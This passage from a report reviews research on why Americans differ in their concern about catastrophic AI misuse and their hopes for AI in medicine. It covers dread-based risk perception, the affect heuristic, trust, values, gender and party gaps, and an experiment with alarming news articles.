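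In Clearer Thinking's regression, personal traits hardly helped to predict how concerned someone was about AI. All 12 traits, including age, sex, income, politics and religion, together explained 8% of the variation in average concern. Judging by the published spread of scores, a researcher who guessed that everyone was as concerned as the average person would typically be off by about 0.93 points. Using all 12 traits would reduce that error only to about 0.89 points.

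The quarter-point difference between women and men is similarly modest. Given that spread of scores, a randomly chosen woman would be more concerned than a randomly chosen man with the same other traits about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the sexes did not differ.

Some of the unexplained 92% is noise, because people don't always give the same answer twice. When Annenberg asked the same people about AI's overall impact in spring and again in summer, their answers correlated at 0.64. But an average of 16 ratings is steadier than a single answer, so noise probably accounts for only a small part of the unexplained variation. Most of that variation comes from differences between people of the same age, sex and background.

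Medical research is the main exception. Heavy users and people who hadn't used AI in the past month differ by 41 points on it, a gap as wide as the one McClain and colleagues found between AI experts and the public on medical care.

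## What drives the judgements

The 12 personal traits that Clearer Thinking examined explained only 8% of the variation in concern about AI, so other factors must explain most of it. Researchers have looked at the nature of the danger, people's feelings and beliefs, and what people read about AI. The table shows what each explanation implies for the two judgements and what kind of evidence there is on AI.

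| Explanation | Catastrophic misuse | Medical benefit | Main evidence on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dread and unfamiliarity | Frightens people even if they think it unlikely | No clear prediction | Ratings of military scenarios |
| Liking or disliking AI | Seems less likely to people who like AI | Seems more likely to people who like AI | Correlations |
| Trust and experience | Seems less likely to people who trust science or use AI | Seems more likely to the same people | Correlations |
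| Values | Depends on the value | Depends on the value | Correlations |
| Alarming news | Seems more likely after reading it | May seem less likely | One experiment |

Most of what researchers know about attitudes to AI comes from correlations between survey answers, which can't show that one thing causes another. Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed were surveys, and only about 12% were survey experiments, which can show causation because they assign people to treatments at random. Most of the research also concerns AI in general rather than weapons or medicine.

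### Dread and unfamiliarity

Ruth puts the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 3% but fears it more than anything else about AI. The psychologist Paul Slovic offered an explanation for fears like hers in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In one of the studies behind his work, 175 people rated 90 hazards, from hair dyes and bicycles to nuclear power plants, on 18 characteristics. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so Slovic could summarise them with two scales, dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards score high on dread if they seem uncontrollable, deadly, catastrophic and unfair to those they harm, and high on unfamiliarity if they seem new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show their effects.

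Slovic found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths more closely. People rated nuclear war near the extreme for dread and genetic engineering near the extreme for unfamiliarity. An epidemic that someone started with AI's help would presumably score high on both.

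*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) contrasts this approach with that of the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who concentrated on possible outcomes and their probabilities. If only these mattered, Ruth should fear an AI-assisted epidemic no more than an ordinary one with the same chance and death toll. On Slovic's account, she may reasonably find the AI-assisted epidemic worse because a person would have chosen to cause it.

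Polls on AI only partly fit Slovic's theory. Large majorities express concern when a pollster names AI-made biological weapons. But in Anthropic's survey, more people worried about losing jobs than about terrorism. Americans who compared messages about AI also found those on jobs and children more compelling than those on weapons, and ranked human extinction last. If dread alone determined the ranking, extinction would have come first. Slovic's theory explains how risky a hazard seems to people already thinking about it, not which dangers come to mind when a pollster offers a long list.

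The best evidence on weapons comes from the nine-country study by Jungherr and colleagues, in which respondents judged how appropriate six military uses of AI were. Three uses were lethal and three were not, and the AI's independence from humans varied within each set. In every country people were less supportive of the lethal uses. They were least supportive of a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, which combines two of the features that make a hazard dreadful, lethality and lack of human control. However, the scenarios also differed in other ways (one was about satellite images and another about evacuation routes), and people can find a weapon inappropriate without fearing it.

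Slovic's scales come from average ratings of many hazards. They help explain why people in general fear nuclear power more than bicycles, but not why one person fears an epidemic more than her neighbour does. Because they describe hazards, they are also little help in explaining how people judge cures.

### The affect heuristic

Psychologists use "affect" to mean the good or bad feeling that people associate with a thing. Slovic, Peters and colleagues, in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, describe two ways people understand risk, one analytic and based on logic and probability theory, the other quick and based on feeling. The affect heuristic is a shortcut of the quick kind. People consult the same overall feeling about AI whether a pollster asks how dangerous it is or how useful it is. Those who like AI will therefore tend to see less danger and more benefit, and those who dislike it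 the reverse.

In the real world, risk and benefit tend to go together, because governments ban things that are dangerous and useless. Yet people tend to rate risky things as less beneficial. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that this pattern depended on how people felt about the activity they were rating. If they liked it, they usually judged its risks low and its benefits high.

This was only a correlation, and it had another possible explanation. Someone who has carefully weighed nuclear power and found it worthwhile might give that overall verdict when asked about either its risks or its benefits. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested whether feelings were responsible.

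The first experiment used time pressure, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on feelings. At the University of Western Australia, 54 psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and explosives, on seven-point scales. They were randomly assigned to answer either within a 5.2-second limit or with no time limit.

| | Time pressure | No time pressure |
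| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 28 | 26 |
| Average time for each risk rating | 4.4 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Correlation of risk and benefit across items, using average ratings | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Average correlation within one student's ratings | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Average correlation across students for a single item | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| Items with a statistically significant negative correlation | 13 of 23 | 2 of 23 |

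The correlation across students for a single item matters most for polls, because it shows whether people who see less danger in a technology also see more benefit in it. Without time pressure there was hardly any link, with a correlation of −0.12 accounting for only about 1% of the variation. With time pressure the link was clear. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation went from 0.07 without time pressure to −0.71 with it.

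The experiment was small, though, and its participants were mostly women of about 19. The difference between −0.45 and −0.33 fell just short of statistical significance, even though the researchers used a test that counted only differences in the direction they had predicted. By the more common two-sided test, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers also didn't measure anyone's feelings, so hurried students might instead have fallen back on an opinion they had formed earlier by careful thought.

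Finucane and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found stronger correlations because participants worked quickly through the ratings during a longer session. The same could happen in an online poll with dozens of questions. If so, some of the link between fear and pessimism in AI polls may come from haste, and the link might be weaker if respondents had more time.

In the second experiment, 219 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. One group read that the risks were high, another that they were low, a third that the benefits were high and a fourth that they were low. Each text covered only risks or only benefits, so a purely analytical reader of a text about risk would have had no reason to change their rating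 of the benefits.

Many students who read about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology changed their ratings of both. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Each of the four kinds of text covered three technologies, and in 10 of the 12 combinations the rating that the text didn't address moved in the predicted direction. Both exceptions were texts describing low benefits.

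The effect was much less regular in individual students. Of the 657 pairs of before-and-after ratings, the text changed the rating it was meant to change in 331. Among these, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23% and did not change in 31%. So both parts of the theory held in only about 23% of all cases (0.45 × 331/657). Some movement in both directions is normal when people rate the same thing twice. But when the text had no effect on the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved as predicted only slightly more often than it moved the opposite way (20% against 15%), so the two-to-one ratio when the text did have an effect probably isn't just noise.

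This is evidence of a cause because the researchers controlled what people read, but it has gaps. No group read an irrelevant text for comparison, and students who rated the same technologies twice in one sitting may have guessed what the researchers wanted. The analysis of the 331 successful cases also compares people the text persuaded with people it didn't, and these groups weren't randomly assigned.

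### Does liking AI explain both judgements?

Biology would be an unusually good test of the affect heuristic. Suppose a pollster tells respondents that an AI model can troubleshoot virology experiments as well as top virologists. Respondents who reason from this fact should raise their estimates of both benefits and misuse, because the model could help makers of biological weapons as well as vaccine developers. Those who are impressed by the model and rely on that feeling should expect more cures and fewer attacks. The available studies of AI don't include this experiment and offer only indirect tests.

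Eom and colleagues grouped respondents by their regard for science, a measure that combined trust in scientific knowledge, respect for scientists' role in public decisions and confidence that science benefits society. The table shows how many in each group chose one of the top two of five answers about AI's effect on society.

| Regard for science | AI is beneficial | AI is risky |
| --- | --- | --- |
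| Low | 18% | 53% |
| Moderate | 22% | 44% |
| High | 37% | 48% |

People with a high regard for science were about twice as likely as those with a low regard to see a large benefit. The two groups differed by less than five points on risk, which could be due to chance if the groups were about the same size. Risk did not fall steadily as benefit rose, as it should have if people who admire science simply liked AI more and that feeling produced both judgements. Admiration for science therefore seems to affect hopes for AI without doing much to reduce fears of it.

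The same survey has another result that a single feeling about AI can't easily explain. When the question changed from AI's risk to society to its risk to the respondent personally, the share in the top two categories fell from 49% to 24%, while the equivalent share for benefit stayed at about 25%. People's overall feeling about AI presumably didn't change between the two questions.

Most respondents to the survey also held mixed views. About 86% thought AI would be at least somewhat risky for society and 75% thought it would be at least somewhat beneficial, so at least 61% thought both. The public therefore doesn't divide neatly into people who see only risks and people who see only benefits. This is still consistent with the affect heuristic, which requires only that people who see more benefit tend to see less risk.

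Evidence on the other side comes from a 2024 survey in which Palm and colleagues asked whether AI would have a positive or negative impact on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The answers were so closely correlated that a single underlying factor accounted for about three-quarters of their variation. Yet someone who had considered each subject separately might well expect AI to improve health care and destroy jobs. A general feeling about AI would explain why so few people gave such mixed answers, but so would a habit of ticking the same column down a list.

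### Benefits, risks and military AI

Jungherr and colleagues measured perceived benefits and risks on separate scales, averaging responses to four statements for each. The benefits included economic growth and help against existential threats to humanity, while the risks included unemployment, loss of control and existential threats from AI itself. Neither scale included a statement about medicine or weapons.

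In the main results, each extra point on the seven-point benefit scale was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, and each extra point on the risk scale with 0.10 points more, holding the other scale constant. The main results don't include the correlation between the two scales, which would be the simplest test of the affect heuristic.

The affect heuristic predicts the result for benefits but not the result for risks. If both scales only reflected how much people liked AI, those who saw more risk should have been less supportive. Besides strategic necessity, the researchers suggest another explanation, that people who give high risk scores may consider AI important rather than bad. A more mundane explanation is that some people give high answers to almost every question, which would raise their scores for benefits, risks and support together. People were surveyed only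 once, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

General views of AI predicted attitudes even to the autonomous lethal system. With the predictors on a common scale, perceived benefits had a coefficient of 0.74, compared with −0.17 for the moral conviction that machines should never make life-and-death decisions. People who expect AI to help the economy were much more willing to accept an AI that kills without human approval, which is hard to explain unless attitudes to everyday AI carry over to weapons.

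The study is still a poor guide to views on catastrophic misuse. Its questions were about what armies should do, and a person who wants their own country to have AI weapons may be terrified of terrorists getting them. Hawkishness, or readiness to use military force, was the strongest predictor after perceived benefits, but it would presumably matter much less for views on a terrorist's virus.

### Trust, experience and openness to innovation

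People who trust scientists and companies have reason to expect less misuse of AI and more benefit from it, since they can count on someone competent to prevent the misuse and deliver the benefits. Palm and colleagues tested a version of this idea. The table uses their regression to compare people at opposite ends of three seven-point scales, holding sex, education, use of AI and other traits constant.

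| From the lowest to the highest answer | Concern about AI | Benefits outweigh risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science can overcome almost any problem | −1.0 | +1.3 |
| Silicon Valley's innovators should have freedom to innovate | −1.0 | +2.2 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | +1.3 | −1.0 |

On seven-point scales, these differences are several times as large as the gap of about 0.3 points between women and men. But the last two statements are themselves opinions about technology companies and AI. Someone who wants scientists to understand every problem before they release more AI is already concerned about AI, so the correlation partly reflects the same attitude measured twice. The question about science is a better test, though it measures optimism about what science can do more than trust in scientists.

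The opposite signs in the two columns don't support the affect heuristic, because the second column comes from a single question about whether benefits outweigh risks. Anyone who becomes more worried should give a lower answer to it even if their view of the benefits hasn't changed.

Biały and colleagues note that people's trust in AI diagnosis may come partly from their trust in the health care system. If so, someone who has good doctors may expect AI to help patients without knowing anything about the technology. Americans' low trust in AI companies would then lower their confidence that the companies will prevent misuse more than it lowers their hopes for AI in medicine. No survey in this report tests this directly.

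The link between using AI and thinking well of it is just as hard to interpret, because people who expect to like a tool are more willing to try it. Researchers could test whether experience changes people's views by giving a random half of a group of non-users a free subscription and comparing everyone's answers some months later.

Experience with AI may affect views of medicine and weapons differently. Palm and colleagues cite a study by Horowitz and colleagues (2024), in which people more familiar with AI were more supportive of autonomous vehicles and autonomous surgery, but not of autonomous weapons. A general liking for AI should have raised support for all three. The pattern makes sense if people learn from experience, since using a chatbot to draft letters provides some evidence that AI is competent, and competence is much less reassuring in a weapon than in a surgeon.

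### Values

The cultural theory of risk holds that people judge dangers partly by what kind of society they want. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) applied it to AI in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, using a survey of 3,524 US adults from May 2021. They measured individualism (the belief that people should look after themselves without interference), egalitarianism, general aversion to risk, and techno-scepticism (unease about new technology and the motives behind it).

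The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions fitted together. They drew a diagram with arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects, in this case from personal traits and values to perceived benefit, and from all of these to support for using or regulating AI. A computer then found the strength of each arrow that best reproduced the correlations in the data. To take invented figures, if one extra point of techno-scepticism lowers perceived benefit by 0.4 points, and each point of perceived benefit raises support for AI by 0.5, then an extra point of techno-scepticism lowers support by 0.2 points through perceived benefit (0.4 × 0.5). If it also lowers support directly by 0.1, the total effect is −0.3.

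O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested whether values mattered by refitting their model without the effects of values. Including values raised the share of variation the model explained from 11% to 26% for perceived benefit to society, and from 8% to 20% for support for government regulation. Perceived benefit strongly predicted support for using AI but was much less closely related to support for regulating it. This may help explain why many people hope for AI cures and also want strict rules.

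The model can't show that values cause these attitudes, because the researchers chose the direction of the arrows and, as they point out, a different diagram can fit the same data equally well. The measure of techno-scepticism also included the statement that technology has become "dangerous and unmanageable", which is close to an opinion about AI. The survey didn't measure how likely people thought any harm was, so it provides evidence about their views on benefits and policy but not about their expectations of misuse.

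A survey of the public asked separately about using AI in medicine and in weapons. Before the questions on each, respondents read one sentence for and one against, for example that AI could detect diseases earlier than doctors but might make errors that doctors don't understand. Public support was similar across the six applications in the survey, while technically trained students strongly supported medical diagnosis and were wary of autonomous weapons. The similar levels of public support would make sense if many people were relying on a general feeling about AI. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and people who have since used AI may make finer distinctions.

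Some values were associated with support for AI in unexpected ways. Egalitarians were more supportive of AI weapons, perhaps because they had read in the text that such weapons would put fewer service members in danger. People who disliked risk were more supportive of AI in general, although they are usually more sceptical of new technologies.

### Explanations of the gap between women and men

That last result appears to conflict with a popular explanation of why women are more concerned about AI than men, which is that women are more averse to risk. If risk aversion goes with more support for AI, it should make women more favourable, not less. However, the model held techno-scepticism constant, and caution may itself make people sceptical of technology, so the result could hide part of the effect of risk aversion. In the same model, men saw more benefit in AI than women with the same four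 values did, so risk aversion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Women may also have more to fear from AI. Palm and colleagues cite studies in which women worried about medical harm, misuse of their data, and AI's effects on their children and personal security. They also mention discrimination and the small share of women in the companies that build AI. Greater exposure to such harms would explain a gap in attitudes to AI in general, but not one on catastrophic misuse, because an engineered virus would threaten both sexes. Differences between the sexes on weapons are small and inconsistent, which fits this explanation, though nobody has measured exposure and fear of misuse in the same survey.

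The "white male effect" suggests that explaining the gender gap in risk perception means explaining why some men worry so little, rather than why women worry. In 1994, James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz found that white men in the United States rated environmental health risks lower than white women and than men and women of other races did. About 30% of the white men, who saw very little risk in anything, accounted for most of the gap. They tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative than other people, and to trust institutions and experts more. Men and women of other races gave fairly similar ratings, so the researchers doubted that biology explained the difference. They thought white men might see less risk because they had more control over technology and gained more from it.

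If the same applies to AI, white men should differ from everyone else in their views of both misuse and benefits. Palm and colleagues found no clear difference in concern between white respondents and others (−0.06 points, with a margin of error of about ±0.18). But they entered race and sex separately, so their estimate averages the racial gap across men and women. If white men were 0.4 points less concerned than other men, and race made no difference among women, the average gap would be only about 0.2 points, which is within their margin of error. A proper test needs an extra term for people who are both white and male.

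### Age, party and religion

Older Americans may have greater hope for medical research out of self-interest, since they are more likely to need new treatments. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues provide some support for this. Older respondents were less favourable to AI in general, but much less hostile to its use in medical diagnosis than in self-driving cars or recommendation systems. Another possible explanation is that they were more willing to accept a diagnosis that a doctor can check than a car that drives itself.

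Older and more conservative people in that survey supported AI weapons and AI that predicts crime more than others did. Older voters in the AIPI poll might therefore have preferred safety review over speed because they were concerned about security, rather than because they disliked AI.

Values are a less plausible explanation of the partisan gap. In 2021, conservatives were more hesitant than liberals about using AI, but by September 2026 Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to call its risks very serious. Individualism and egalitarianism don't normally change that quickly. Voters may instead be following politicians, since President Trump has resisted a slowdown. Confirming this would take an experiment, such as telling a random half of Republicans about Trump's position before asking all of them about misuse.

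The mixed findings on religion may reflect different mechanisms. Palm and colleagues cite two studies, neither of them about weapons. In one, strongly religious Polish students were more prone to fear of AI. In the other, thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendations. A believer could object to machines that seem to take over a human role and still feel humble enough to accept a machine's advice.

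### News coverage and human-like language

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether describing AI as if it were human changes people's views of it. Critics argue that such language makes AI seem more capable than it is. If they are right, this language could raise both fears of misuse and hopes for cures.

Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans through Prolific and analysed the answers of 815 who passed a reading test. They randomly assigned each person to one of five sets of articles. Four sets gave neutral explanations of either the models underlying chatbots or recommendation systems, with one set using human-like language and one avoiding it for each topic. For example, one version mentioned how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind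 them. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

The researchers reported Bayes factors, which show how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than another. When they combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The outcomes included whether AI would match human doctors within 10 to 20 years and whether humans might lose control of AI. The wording of one article evidently matters little, though a single session can't rule out a small effect that builds up over years of reading such language.

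Ninety-seven participants read the fifth set of articles, which warned of catastrophic dangers and compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons. They became more negative about AI's overall impact on society. The Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the evidence for a change rather than its size, was about 147,000. They also became less confident in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. One question about testing was closely related to catastrophic misuse, as it asked whether testing could prevent an AI system's use for harmful purposes.

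Both results come from comparing the same people before and after reading, rather than comparing them with people who read something else. This is a modest weakness for the result on overall impact, because the question was identical both times. It is more serious for the result on safety testing, because participants answered different questions before and after reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions tended to produce more doubtful answers, confidence would have seemed to fall even if the articles had no effect. The researchers could check this by comparing the change with the change among readers of the neutral articles.

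The experiment with alarming articles is also the closest AI equivalent to Finucane and colleagues' experiment with one-sided texts. According to the affect heuristic, reading only about danger should have lowered people's expectations of benefit. The question about overall impact can't test this because it combines good and bad effects. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles changed expectations that AI would match human doctors, so it's unclear whether they affected views of AI in medicine. It was inconclusive even for expectations about loss of control, although the articles were about catastrophic risks.

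The experiment makes it more plausible that weeks of stories about rogue agents could have made Americans' overall view of AI more negative in the September 2026 polls. It doesn't estimate how long such an effect lasts. Participants answered right after reading several pages and passing a test on them, whereas most people glance at a headline and may not be polled until a month later.
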